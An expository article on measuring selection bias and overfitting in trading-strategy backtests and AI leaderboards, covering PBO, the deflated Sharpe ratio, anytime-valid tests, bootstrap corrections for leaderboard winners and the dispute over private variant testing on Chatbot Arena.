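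The levels are less helpful, because the simulation adjusted each strategy's returns so that the Sharpe ratio over the whole period was exactly 0, 1 or 2. A useless strategy that did well in one half therefore had to do equally badly in the other, which is why PBO was close to 1 when all of them were useless. Real returns aren't adjusted this way. If a useless strategy's luck in one half is independent of its luck in the other, the winner is equally likely to finish at any rank out of sample, and PBO averages about 0.5. So a PBO of 0.7 on real data doesn't mean that one of the candidates has a Sharpe ratio of 1.

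The four-block example resembles the simulation more than it resembles real luck. The three models' averages are within a point of each other, while the block scores differ by more than 20 points, so a model that is ahead on one half of the blocks will almost certainly be behind on the other.

Bailey and colleagues ran a more natural test on the random prices and the day-of-the-month rule from the earlier example, where the best Sharpe ratio was 1.27. PBO was 55%, and 53% of the winners had negative Sharpe ratios out of sample. They then added a real effect to the prices by raising returns on the first five days of each month. The best Sharpe ratio was now 1.54, close enough to the earlier figure that an investor looking only at Sharpe ratios would have had trouble telling the real pattern from the imaginary one. PBO, however, dropped to 13%.

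They also checked PBO's accuracy by generating 1,000 tables for each of many settings and comparing the average PBO with a theoretical value. The average error was 2.1 percentage points. The largest was 9.9 points, where PBO averaged 24.7% and should have been 14.8%, and nearly all the errors were overestimates. However, these tables had the same artificial constraint on the Sharpe ratios, and a researcher has only one table, whose PBO could be much further off than an average over 1,000.

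### When the rows are tasks

Researchers have also applied PBO to AI trading systems. Gencay, for example, calculated it with 16 blocks for strategies that a language model had found. But nobody appears to have published a PBO for an AI leaderboard, so the four-block example only illustrates how the calculation could work.

Some studies come close to measuring PBO. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) repeatedly divided a set of benchmarks in two, and the top two models swapped places in 30% to 50% of the splits. PBO counts only splits in which the leader drops to the median or below, so it could be much lower for the same models. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) describes a test of 899 questions on which the leading model stayed first in 94% of random half-size samples. If both halves of a split behave like those samples, that model leads both in at least 88% of splits, and PBO on random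 halves is at most about 0.12.

Whether to shuffle the tasks before cutting them into blocks depends on what the test is for. Suppose that blocks 1 and 2 in the example contain tasks from web projects, which model A is good at, and blocks 3 and 4 contain tasks from data-analysis projects, which model B is good at. Keeping the blocks this way tests whether A's lead carries over to different work. If the tasks were shuffled first, every block would contain about the same mixture. With enough tasks, A would then lead by about a point nearly everywhere and PBO would be close to 0, although the score on each task is unchanged, because the shuffled version tests whether A would win again on the same mixture of work.

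Related tasks should stay in the same block when the buyer's own work will differ from the benchmark. Ten bug fixes from one software repository share code, and ten questions about one passage share its text. If a split puts five of the ten on each side, a model that happens to handle that code or passage well scores higher on both sides, and its lead looks more dependable than it is.

*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) shows how much the grouping can matter. The paper estimates how closely the scores of five fine-tuned versions of one small model would rise and fall together on a fresh test. The score combined mathematics problems with MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The typical correlation between two versions was 0.46 when individual questions were drawn at random for the fresh test, and 0.92 when whole MMLU subjects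 were drawn. On a real leaderboard, the same change cut the third-ranked model's lead from 1.81 standard errors to 1.61, which is very close to the threshold for the usual 5% test.

Coding tasks divide naturally into blocks by repository, exam questions by subject, and benchmarks assembled from older datasets by source. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for agents that help maintain industrial equipment. Its benchmark has six subsets, including chillers and hydraulic pumps, and the paper suggests ranking agents on five and testing the ranking on the sixth. CSCV would instead rank agents on three subsets and test the ranking on the other three, which gives 20 possible splits.

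Real repositories are rarely the same size, so several small ones may have to share a block. If one repository supplies more than half of the tasks, equal blocks are impossible without splitting it. An alternative is to give each half its share of every repository's tasks, as *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) does with the coding benchmark SWE-bench. This suits a buyer who expects the same mixture of repositories in future, but it provides little evidence about performance on an unfamiliar repository.

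Tied scores are another problem. They almost never occur when strategies are compared by return, but two models can easily solve the same number of tasks. In one competition that Patel and colleagues discuss, 20 teams had only eight different public scores. Whoever calculates PBO needs to choose a rule for ties, such as averaging over all the tied winners, before looking at the results.

### What a buyer should do about a high PBO

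A high PBO means the top position on a leaderboard is a poor guide to which model will do best on other tasks. It doesn't mean the models are bad, or that the leader is worse than the rest. The buyer could reasonably pick the cheapest of the leading models, or test a few on some of the buyer's own work.

The block scores may also be more useful than the average. In the example, a company that builds websites should probably buy A, even though PBO is 1, because A has a large lead on both web blocks. A company that doesn't know what work is coming might prefer C, which never wins an in-sample half but scores higher out of sample than the in-sample winner in five of the six splits.

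A low PBO gives the buyer good reason to think that the leader's advantage holds across the benchmark. Whether it also holds for the buyer's work depends on how closely the benchmark resembles that work. Bailey and colleagues raise the same concern about financial markets that change after the data ends. A strategy can perform well in every block of a long calm period and still fail in the next crisis.

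### Ranks, weak candidates and overlapping splits

PBO depends only on how the candidates rank, so it doesn't show whether closely matched models are all excellent or all terrible. Adding ten points to every score in the four-block example leaves PBO at 1. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a group of equally skilful strategies will have a high PBO. Conversely, when every strategy is bad but one is reliably better than the rest, PBO can be near zero while the probability of loss is high.

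In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading*, Gort, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained trading agents with three learning algorithms, tried 50 settings of each, and rejected any algorithm with a PBO of 10% or more. PPO (8.0%) and TD3 (9.6%) passed, while SAC (21.3%) failed. The market then crashed twice during the two-month test. PPO lost 35%, but TD3 lost 59.1%, nearly as much as the rejected SAC (59.5%) and more than an equal holding of all ten currencies (48%). Researchers should therefore always report PBO alongside the actual out-of-sample scores.

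PBO is a share of splits, not a p-value, so a 10% limit on PBO does not set the chance of wrongly rejecting a sound agent at 10%, although Gort and colleagues describe it that way. The same problem applies to the 5% limit that the original paper suggests.

Weak candidates cause a different problem by making the median easier to beat. If three models that score 40 in every block are added to the original A, B and C, the in-sample winner finishes at least fourth from the bottom out of six in every split. ω is then at least 4/7, and PBO falls from 1 to 0 even though the choice between A, B and C has not improved.

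Including weak configurations can lower the PBO, because the selected configuration then beats the median more easily. *Learning low-frequency temporal patterns for quantitative trading* reports a PBO of 1.7% for 21,653 configurations, many from a very broad search that included networks whose training had failed. On its own, a narrower search of 1,512 configurations, chosen after seeing the earlier results, had a PBO of 6.3%. A public leaderboard full of old models would have the same problem, since a current model would beat the median on almost any set of tasks.

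One remedy is to include only models that the buyer would seriously consider, although omitting serious candidates that lost can also make PBO too low. Bailey and colleagues want researchers to include every strategy they actually tested, but only the final version from a search that improves a strategy step by step. Gencay includes every strategy that the agent recorded. Either rule is defensible if the researcher adopts it before seeing the PBO, and publishing the figure both ways takes little extra work. The average drop from in-sample to out-of-sample score is a useful check because hopeless candidates don't affect it. In the four-block example, it stays at 8.4 points when the three weak models are added.

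The last difficulty is that the splits overlap, so they are far from independent. They all rearrange the same 16 blocks, each one has a mirror image with the halves swapped, and two random splits share half of their in-sample blocks on average. Bailey and colleagues nevertheless use a formula for independent observations to calculate that 12,870 splits estimate PBO to within 0.01. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* objects that correlation between splits distorts standard errors and significance tests. In a different problem, *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) used a standard correction for overlapping splits, which made the interval about seven times as wide.

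Overlapping splits can still be useful. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) found that using 100 of them instead of one helped recover the true ranking of a set of learning algorithms about as much as a study 92 times larger. But those algorithms can learn something different from each split, whereas CSCV only rearranges fixed scores. Its thousands of splits keep the result from depending on one arbitrary choice of half, but they can't add information beyond what the 16 blocks contain. Recalculating PBO with each block left out in turn would give a better idea of how much it depends on individual blocks.

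*Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* also criticizes CSCV for not preserving chronological order. Only one of the 12,870 splits uses the first half of the record to choose a strategy and the second half to test it. In most of the others, the strategy is chosen using some data from after the test period. For share prices or forecasting questions, this is a good reason to report the chronological split separately.

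## Whether corrected backtests predict later results

The deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) and the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) are calculated from past data. If they work, strategies that pass them should do better in later years than strategies that fail. Researchers have followed large groups of backtested strategies over time, but without correcting the backtests. The experiments that do apply the corrections are much smaller.

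### How ordinary backtests hold up

Banks sell rule-based trading strategies to institutional investors such as pension funds, and advertise them with backtests. *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (Liu, 2026) followed 1,726 of these strategies from ten institutions. It compared the last 12 months of each backtest with the first 12 months after launch, and rescaled both returns to a volatility of 10% a year so that riskier strategies wouldn't look better.

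Among the 1,694 strategies with a full year of live data, the average return fell from 4.1% a year to 1.0%. At 10% volatility, this means the Sharpe ratio fell from 0.41 to 0.10. The true drop is probably larger, because the data excludes trading costs and strategies that banks tested but never launched. Liu works for the asset manager that supplied the data.

Liu's explanation is that many strategies launch after similar strategies have done unusually well. To test this, Liu sorted the strategies into five equal groups by how well similar strategies had done in the year before launch, compared with their long-run average. Returns improved by about 0.8 percentage points in the group launched after the weakest performance by similar strategies. They fell by about 3.5 to 4.5 points in the two groups launched after the strongest performance, although the margins of error are wide.

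Other results in the paper fit this explanation less well. When Liu measured returns relative to similar strategies, the regression coefficient on market conditions was positive. Under the paper's definition of decay, this means that strategies launched in hot markets held up better against their peers, but Liu interprets it as the opposite. Liu also found that returns just before launch were no higher than in the previous three years, so banks weren't launching each strategy at its peak. But those three years are also part of the backtest, and a rule tuned to the whole historical record would look good throughout it and get worse at launch.

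Liu suggests lowering the expected return by 5 percentage points for each standard deviation that conditions before launch were above average. This looks too large, because Liu's top and bottom groups differed by only roughly 4 to 5 points. The top and bottom fifths of a bell curve are about 2.8 standard deviations apart on average, which implies a reduction of less than 2 points per standard deviation.

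The backtests had some predictive value. Among strategies of the same type and launch year, an extra percentage point of return before launch was associated with an extra 0.14 points afterwards. A single year of returns is so noisy that, ignoring Liu's other controls, one would expect a slope of about 0.14 even if the strategies' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.4 and didn't change at launch. The slope fell to 0.03 when Liu measured later returns relative to similar strategies, which Liu takes as evidence that backtests mostly reflect market conditions. However, Liu didn't rescale the relative returns to 10% volatility, so some of that fall may come from the change in units.

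The data doesn't include the number of versions each bank tried, so it can't show how much of the drop was due to selection bias. An older study has some data on this from Quantopian, a now-closed website where members of the public wrote and backtested trading algorithms. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, by four Quantopian employees (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016), compared the backtests of 888 algorithms with at least six months of later results. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance, which corresponds to a correlation below 0.16. The more backtests a user had run, the larger the gap between the backtest and the later result, as one would expect from selection bias.

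Luck alone causes a standard deviation of about 1.4 in an annualized Sharpe ratio measured over only six months, so even a perfect backtest couldn't have predicted it closely. Still, a machine-learning model that combined many features of each backtest explained 17% of the variation for algorithms it hadn't trained on. The backtest's volatility and largest loss were more useful predictors than its Sharpe ratio.

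In a comment under Wiecki and colleagues' announcement, a winner of Quantopian's first contest said they had picked stocks for the algorithm by searching the web for lists like "best performing stocks of 2013", the period the backtest had to cover. The algorithm did very well in the one-month live contest but performed badly afterward. Counting trials wouldn't have exposed the flaw in this backtest, because the winner chose the stocks already knowing how they had done.

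### A search with every trial recorded

None of the 18 trading-agent studies that Xu and colleagues reviewed applied the DSR, PBO or any other correction for multiple trials. Gencay's experiments from August 2026 are therefore some of the only evidence on how well corrected backtests of language-model agents predict later results.

Gencay's agent built strategies from a fixed set of measures based on prices and trading volume. The software tested each strategy on 453 large US stocks from 2017 to 2021, the design period, and recorded the result. The agent never saw its strategies' results for 2022 to 2025, which Gencay reserved for judging the winning strategy.

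The largest search, with 102 trials, used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Its best strategy bet against recent price moves, taking trading volume into account, and chose its stocks again each month. The strategy's Sharpe ratio fell from 1.69 in the design period to 0.18 afterwards. Over the four later years it gained 4.7%, while holding the stocks in equal amounts gained 40.8%.

Gencay also ran the search with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, varied the settings of a single proposal, repeated a shorter version of the GPT-4.1 search five times, and tried a different market:

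| Search | Sharpe ratio in design period | Later Sharpe ratio | DSR | PBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks, GPT-4.1, 102 trials | 1.69 | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.01 |
| Stocks, Claude Sonnet 5, 80 valid strategies | 0.44 | −0.33 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| Stocks, one proposal with varied settings, 21 trials | −0.80 | −0.75 | 0.001 | 0.11 |
| Stocks, five repeated runs, 18 trials each | not reported | 0.59 to 0.70 | 0.15 to 0.29 | not reported |
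| 39 funds, 20 trials | 0.37 | −0.23 | not reported | 0.80 |

Gencay explains that PBO did not indicate overfitting in the 102-trial search because most of the candidates lost money, so the median was easy to beat. The DSR of 0.86 fell short of the usual 0.95, and the later results justified caution. But those results cover only four years, and the 95% confidence interval for the later Sharpe ratio runs from −0.80 to 1.14, so the strategy may still have had some merit.

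PBO did better on the 39 exchange-traded funds, which hold shares, bonds, commodities and currencies. Gencay calculated a PBO of 0.80 using only data from the design period, 2007 to 2016. The winning strategy then lost 21% between 2017 and 2025.

All five repeated runs found strategies that later made between 26% and 33% over four years, but all five strategies failed the DSR. Gencay counts these as correct rejections, because profits of that size could easily be luck. Holding all the stocks equally had a Sharpe ratio of 0.60 over the same years, so the five strategies may not have added anything. The five results also aren't independent, since three of the runs produced nearly identical strategies.

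Gencay concludes that each method caught the kind of failure it was designed for. That is fair for the individual cases, but the figures did less well as predictions. The strategies with the best later results had a low DSR, and the lowest PBO came before one of the biggest drops. A handful of searches is too few to show whether either figure predicts later results.

In the test on 39 funds, Gencay did certify two passive investments, because the confidence intervals for their later Sharpe ratios lay entirely above zero. One was a fund tracking the S&P 500, with a later Sharpe ratio of 0.85, and the other was an equal holding of all 39 funds, with 0.71. Both passed because of their performance in the nine later years. In the design period their Sharpe ratios were only 0.42 and 0.33, which by a rough calculation gives a DSR of about 0.91 and 0.85, even if each counts as a single trial. A buyer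 who required a DSR of 0.95 would have rejected both.

Two other results from the same data show that a profit alone proves little. A portfolio with random weights gained 23% over the nine later years. The rules that Gencay had used in practice to trade gold earned 34% in the design period, then lost 13% while the gold price rose 257%.

These experiments come from one author and used two models. The agents had only price and volume data, so an agent that also reads the news might do better. Two design flaws probably helped the agents. The stock list consists mostly of companies that are still large today, which leaves out many that failed. GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, so it may have learned about much of the later period during training. The agents' strategies failed despite these probable advantages, which makes the negative result more convincing.

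### Why leaked information passes

Gencay deliberately gave one strategy, the "oracle", the next day's returns, which the agent's own strategies had no way of using. The oracle's Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the design period and 51.5 in the later years, and its DSR was 1.00. Gencay does not report its PBO.

A strategy's score combines skill, luck and the effect of any leak. Luck in one half of the data doesn't predict luck in the other, so statistics for selection bias are used to check whether performance is too weak or too unstable to rule out luck. But a leak that runs through all the data raises the score in both halves, just as skill does. A skilled strategy and a leaky one could produce identical returns, and any statistic calculated from those returns would then be the same for both.

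Assuming more trials doesn't make the DSR flag the oracle. With scores as spread out as in the 102-trial search, the number of skill-less trials needed for the best score to average 34.7 has more than 1,000 digits. PBO doesn't flag the oracle either, because it ranks first in every half of the data. Holding out 2022 to 2025 also didn't help, because the oracle had access to the next day's returns in those years too.

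A small leak is more dangerous than the oracle, which Gencay describes as deliberately extreme. A leak that raises a Sharpe ratio from 0.5 to 1.5 just makes the strategy look good. In *Hard to Fool*, Zhang (2026) found a leak of this kind while testing 138 hypotheses about bitcoin contracts on Kalshi, a prediction market. Only one hypothesis passed, and it relied on trading volume from the same period it was supposed to predict.

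Leaks are easier to notice when they affect only part of the data. For example, a language model's memory of events mostly ends at its training cutoff, so a sudden drop in performance after that date is suspicious. PBO is poorly suited to finding such a drop because nearly all of its splits mix earlier and later blocks. Gencay aims to prevent leaks instead of detecting them. The agent's menu contains no measure that uses future data, which is safer than just telling a model to avoid such data.

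### Agents that keep searching

Agents make trials very cheap. In a follow-up study, Gencay paid about $1.80 to search 100 strategies with GPT-4.1, or $6.80 with Claude Sonnet 5, and each search took about 30 to 80 minutes. At the lower price, 10,000 strategies would cost around $180. If the spread of scores stayed the same, the DSR threshold would be only about 50% higher than for 100 strategies, but to calculate it, the operator would have to know that the agent had tried 10,000.

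Even with a complete log, the number of options to count depends on how the operator picks the winner. Xu and colleagues give the example of four prompts and three memory settings, which make 12 configurations, each run five times. An operator who picks the configuration with the best average is choosing among 12 options, while one who picks the best single run is choosing among 60.

One precaution is to hold back some data and use it only once. Zhang's system does this, and it uses a language model to generate strategies and ordinary code to check whether they pass. One generated rule, for selling same-day options on a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index, had a Sharpe ratio of 2.94 on the first set of data and 3.34 on the second. On the held-back data, which covered the next six months, the ratio fell to 0.26. The rule may still have some value, because there were only 72 trades in those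 months, but anyone relying on the first two results would have expected far better performance.

Gencay's follow-up instead applied the DSR threshold during the search, raising or lowering it as trials accumulated. Of 37 searches with the threshold, 36 ended with no approved strategy, while all 16 searches without it reported one. The one approved strategy had a later Sharpe ratio of 0.58, with a confidence interval from −0.29 to 1.54. The intervals for all the rejected strategies also included zero. So the threshold made the agent much less likely to recommend a strategy, but one approval is too few to tell whether approved strategies do better than rejected ones.

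Agents can also check results continuously, but a conventional significance test assumes that the sample size was chosen in advance. If an agent checks a useless strategy every day and stops as soon as it looks good, each day adds another chance of a false alarm. Anytime-valid tests solve this problem because their guarantees hold at every sample size (*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, 2026), so a researcher can check the data or stop the test at any time.

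Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?*, designed one for agents that search for trading strategies. It works like a series of bets that a strategy has a real edge:

1. Fix the strategy's rules and costs, and start with 1 unit of imaginary money.
2. Each day, convert the strategy's return after costs into a score Y between −1 and 1.
3. Multiply the money by 1 + λY, where λ is a stake chosen beforehand. With a stake of 0.2, a score of 0.5 multiplies the money by 1.1, and a score of −0.5 multiplies it by 0.9.
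4. Approve the strategy if the money ever reaches 20.

If the strategy has no edge, the bets don't make money on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 times its starting amount is then at most 1 in 20, however long the test runs. The actual test averages the results of five different stakes.

To test several strategies, the researcher divides a fixed budget among them, and a strategy with a smaller share has to reach a higher target. With 24 equal shares, each strategy has to reach 24 × 20 = 480. An agent can add a new strategy at any time by giving it part of the remaining budget, but the strategy starts at 1 and only later returns count. Dropping a strategy doesn't free up its share. The chance of ever approving any useless strategy therefore stays at most 5%, even if the agent bases new strategies on the results of old ones.

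Benhamou and colleagues simulated 3,000 searches in which an agent picked whichever useless strategies had recently done best. At least one of them passed repeated conventional tests in 93% of searches, compared with 1.8% for the new test. They then replayed 24 calendar rules, such as trading only on Mondays or in January, on real prices from 2015 to May 2026. None passed the new test. A January rule passed repeated conventional tests in 2016, although it lost 0.9% a year over the whole period.

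This protection makes real edges slow to detect. In simulations with 24 candidate strategies, the test failed to detect an edge worth 14.4% a year before costs in 30% of runs. When it did detect the edge, it took a median of 2,327 trading days, or about nine years. An edge of 28.8% a year still took about four years. Approval also doesn't show that the edge still exists, because the money may have built up during early years when the strategy worked.

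*Evidence-Gated Research* (2026) uses the same kind of test to decide whether to adopt a new machine-learning model during a search. Fresh, independent observations meet the test's requirements directly, while related ones may have to count as a single block. For an AI benchmark, this would mean scoring each new version of an agent on new tasks, because the developer may have designed that version around the results on the old ones.

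The guarantee also requires that the agent have no information about the future. Benhamou and colleagues warn that a language model can break this condition if its training data covers the years being replayed. The imaginary money could then reach 480 because the model had learned the outcomes in training.

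## Selection bias on AI leaderboards

The score of the agent at the top of a leaderboard may be too high for three reasons, and correcting for one does not correct for the others. The agent is the best of many trials, like the winning backtest in a search, so part of its lead may be luck. The developer may have privately tested several variants and released only the best. The developer may also have kept adjusting the agent until it suited that particular test.

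### The best of ten equal agents

The formula for the expected best of N trials with no skill also works for accuracy scores, with the standard error of a score replacing the standard deviation of a Sharpe ratio. Suppose a developer has ten variants of a coding agent, each of which would solve 78% of tasks in the long run. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, each score has a standard error of √(0.78 × 0.22 / 500), or about 1.85 percentage points. If the ten scores are independent, the best is on average 1.57 standard errors above 78%. A developer who reports the best score can therefore expect to report about 80.9%, which is 2.9 points too high.

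But all ten variants attempt the same 500 tasks. If the tasks happen to be easy for this kind of agent, all ten scores rise together, which doesn't affect which variant wins. With a correlation of 0.8 between the scores, the part that differs between variants has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.8) = 0.45 standard errors. The expected inflation falls to 1.57 × 0.45 × 1.85, or about 1.3 points.

At a correlation of 0.8, two of these variants get different results on about 34 of the 500 tasks. If their results were independent, they would differ on about 172, which would be strange for two versions of one agent. Still, 0.8 may be too high. Yang and Chen estimated 0.46 for fine-tuned versions of a small model, and that value would make the inflation 2.1 points.

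At a correlation of 0.8, trying 100 variants instead of 10 raises the inflation only from 1.3 points to 2.1. Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the inflation.

### Correcting a public leaderboard

The agents on a public leaderboard differ in ability, and some pairs are much more alike than others, so no single correlation describes them all. *SOTA or Luck?*, from November 2026, estimates the inflation from the task results themselves. It uses a bootstrap, a method that treats the benchmark's own tasks as a stand-in for all the tasks that could have been on it:

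1. Start with the benchmark's score matrix, whose rows are tasks.
2. Draw m tasks at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so that a task can come up twice. The paper sets m to N^0.9, which is 268 for a benchmark of N = 500 tasks.
3. Score and rank every agent on the drawn tasks.
4. Take the agent that came first and subtract its score on the full benchmark from its score on the draw. The difference is the luck that helped it win.
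5. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
6. Multiply the average by √(m/N), here 0.73, because a score on 268 tasks is noisier than a score on 500.
7. Subtract the result from the top score on the real leaderboard.

The same calculation gives an adjustment for the agents that came second, third and so on. Like White's Reality Check, the method preserves the correlations between agents.

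An ordinary bootstrap would draw 500 tasks with replacement, as many as the full set contains. This treats the gaps on the leaderboard as real, although the gap between two close rivals is mostly luck. The leader then wins too many of the draws, and the estimated inflation is too low. Smaller draws are noisier, so close rivals change places more often.

The paper illustrates this with two simulated agents that solve 50.0% and 50.5% of tasks in the long run. On 500 tasks, the worse agent wins 43% of the time. The winner's score is 1.2 points too high on average, and the correction reduces this to 0.2. If the better agent solves 60%, it nearly always wins and its score is barely inflated, but the correction still subtracts about 0.2 points. With much smaller draws (m = N^0.6), it subtracts 0.8. The right value of m therefore depends on how close the agents' long-run solve rates are, which nobody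 knows in advance.

The method assumes that the tasks are independent draws from one population and that the set of agents is fixed. The proof that it works also assumes that the agents fall into tiers, with exactly equal ability within a tier and a clear gap between tiers. Under those conditions, the error remaining after the correction shrinks faster than 1/√N as the number of tasks, N, grows. Real agents are rarely exactly equal, and the paper calls the assumption of equal ability an idealization.

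### Fourteen benchmarks

*SOTA or Luck?* applied the correction to 14 benchmarks. The adjustment for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven of them. Eight of the benchmarks show what drives it:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Adjustment | Entries in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 3.86 | 19 |
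| Tau2, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 3.07 | 5 |
| Tau2, retail customer service | 114 | 7 | 84.2 | 2.20 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7 | 1.50 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 0.90 | 13 |
| AlpacaEval 2, answers to instructions | 805 | 208 | 77.8 | 0.53 | 3 |
| Tau2, telecom customer service | 114 | 7 | 98.3 | 0.18 | 1 |
| WildBench, requests from real users | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 0.09 | 2 |

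The benchmarks with the fewest tasks have the largest adjustments. Tau2's telecom test is an exception because its leader is far enough ahead that luck rarely changes the winner.

The leading tier contains the agents that the benchmark can't reliably separate. To find it, the paper records how often each agent lands in each position across the draws and takes the range covering the middle 80%. Starting from the top of the leaderboard, it adds agents to a tier as long as all their ranges share at least one position. Twelve of the 14 benchmarks had more than one entry in the leading tier.

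SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on fixing real problems in 12 software projects, is the most closely studied case. On the February 2026 leaderboard, two agents built on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus tied for first with 79.2%. They came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, while the third-place agent came first in 26.4%. Correcting for selection bias takes 0.90 points off each tied agent's score, lowering both to 78.3%. The correction for first place alone would be 1.12 points.

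The size of the leading tier is less certain than the adjustment. The tier grows from 13 entries to 24 if the ranges cover 95% of the draws instead of 80%. It shrinks to four if the method moves all the tasks from one software project up or down together. The first-place adjustment hardly changes in that case (1.16 points). The draws contain only 268 tasks, so positions vary more than they would in draws of 500.

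The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, or four tasks. Seven of the 13 gains were smaller than the estimated inflation in the top score, 0.9 points. This is a reason to be cautious about small gains, but it doesn't show that those seven were luck, because the previous record was probably inflated too, and the 0.9-point estimate comes from the February 2026 leaderboard rather than the leaderboards at the time of each gain.

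Comparing the old and new leaders task by task would be a better test. Suppose the new leader solves 20 tasks that the old one failed and fails 16 that the old one solved. If the two were equally good, each of those 36 tasks would be like a coin toss, and the new leader would come out at least four tasks ahead about 31% of the time.

### How well the correction works

To check the adjustments, *SOTA or Luck?* split each benchmark's tasks in half at random, much as one does when calculating PBO. It used one half to compute the ranking and the adjustment, and the other to score the winner again. Over 200 splits of each of the 14 benchmarks, the winner's score on the first half was off by an average of 2.38 points. The adjustment reduced this error to 0.73 points. Both errors are larger than on the full benchmarks because each half has fewer tasks.

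The correction reduced the error from 1.96 points to 0.18 on SWE-bench Verified, and from 7.8 to 3.2 on LiveBench's instruction-following test. On Tau2's telecom test, the winner's score was 0.2 points too high before the correction and 0.4 points too low after it.

A simulation modelled on SWE-bench Verified, in which every agent's true ability was known, gave a similar result. The correction reduced the average inflation of the winner's score from 1.41 points to 0.21, while the ordinary bootstrap reduced it to 0.46. The root mean squared error of the winner's score fell less, from 1.97 points to 1.55, because the correction does not remove the uncertainty that comes from testing on only 500 tasks.

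The choice of m, the number of tasks in each draw, matters more than the paper suggests. On SWE-bench Verified, the adjustment for first place rises from 1.12 points with draws of 268 tasks to 1.91 with draws of 12, although the paper describes the adjustments as stable. Of the six values of m the paper tried, the one it chose gives the smallest adjustment on every benchmark, so the published figures are at the cautious end of the range.

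A larger benchmark directly reduces the inflation of the first-place score. By the paper's estimate, cutting this inflation on SWE-bench Verified to half a point would take about 2,500 tasks, and to a tenth of a point about 63,000.

### Variants that nobody publishes

The bootstrap can only correct for selection among agents whose results are in the table. It can't account for variants that developers tested privately and discarded. If every developer on a leaderboard had tried ten equally good variants, with scores correlated at 0.8, and published only the best, every published score would be about 1.3 points too high before any bias from the ranking itself.

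The best-documented case of private testing comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, and a model rated 400 points above another is expected to win ten votes for every one it loses. Developers can't simply train on an answer key, because visitors keep adding new requests and votes, but they can still try many variants of a model and keep the best.

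Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that several companies had done this on a large scale. The researchers sampled about 5,900 of the site's matchups between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. Meta had 27 unreleased variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it launched Llama 4, Google had 10 and Amazon 7. The companies could withdraw a variant without publishing its score. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose own models compete on the site.

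They also entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. The copies got ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena, which operates the site, replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who can publish the higher score and hide the lower one benefits from that noise. With margins of about 20 points, keeping the higher score from two identical copies gains roughly 6 points on average.

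Much of the argument was about how much the gain grows with more variants. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, Singh and colleagues calculate a gain of 17.7 points, while LMArena found about 11 in a simulation. Singh and colleagues multiply the standard error of one rating, about 6.3 points, by √(2 ln N), where N is the number of variants. This gives an upper bound, whereas the formula for the expected maximum gives about 14 points. So the two sides are only a few points apart, and even a gain of 17.7 points means winning only 52.5% of votes against an otherwise equal model.

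The much larger figures in the paper assume that the variants really differ. Its main text puts the gain from testing 20 such variants at about 50 points, although its summary of findings still gives about 100 points for ten. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note written in response to the simulation, objects that this gain combines finding a better model, which is what a benchmark is for, with finding one that scored well by luck.

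The objection is sound. Singh and colleagues give an example with 50 variants whose true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. The expected-maximum formula puts the best measured rating about 48 points above the variants' average. Most of the variation between the measured ratings reflects real differences, so about 43 of those points would be a real advantage and 4 or 5 would be luck. Singh and colleagues nevertheless describe the whole gain as inflation.

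A variant can be better at winning votes on Chatbot Arena without being better at anything else. Meta entered a Llama 4 variant that it had customized to appeal to human voters, according to a statement from the site that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduces. The site said Meta should have made this clearer, and then added Meta's public version.

LMArena also disputes that the testing was unfair or secret. It says that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. In an earlier reply, it stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison points out that this doesn't answer the complaint, because the developer has already used the private scores to decide which model to release.

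New votes reduce the inflation from luck, however. Averaging 3,000 new votes with the 3,000 from before the release roughly halves it. The site, now called Arena, has adopted a version of this remedy. Under its April 2026 policy, a score based on votes from before a model's release is preliminary until enough new votes come in.

Developers may still test several variants, and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* describes sharing those results with them privately. Singh and colleagues had asked for stricter rules, with a limit of perhaps three variants at a time and every score published permanently. Publishing every score would also reveal the number of trials.

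### Tuning against the same test

A developer who tests ten finished variants of an agent and keeps the best uses the scores only once. More often, the developer looks at a score, changes the agent and tests it again, so each round can build on the lucky results of the one before. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez et al., 2024) classifies this as contamination because information from the test influences the system. The scores alone can have this influence, even if no answers leak.

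*Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* (Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues, 2016) simulates a contest in which participants predict a number from 1,000 measurements, all unrelated to it. An attacker submits one model per measurement, keeps the one that improved the public score, and then tries adding each of the others to it. After ten rounds, or nearly 10,000 submissions, the attacker's error on the public leaderboard is about 0.4. Predicting the average every time would give an error of about 1, and the attacker's model should do roughly the same on new data.

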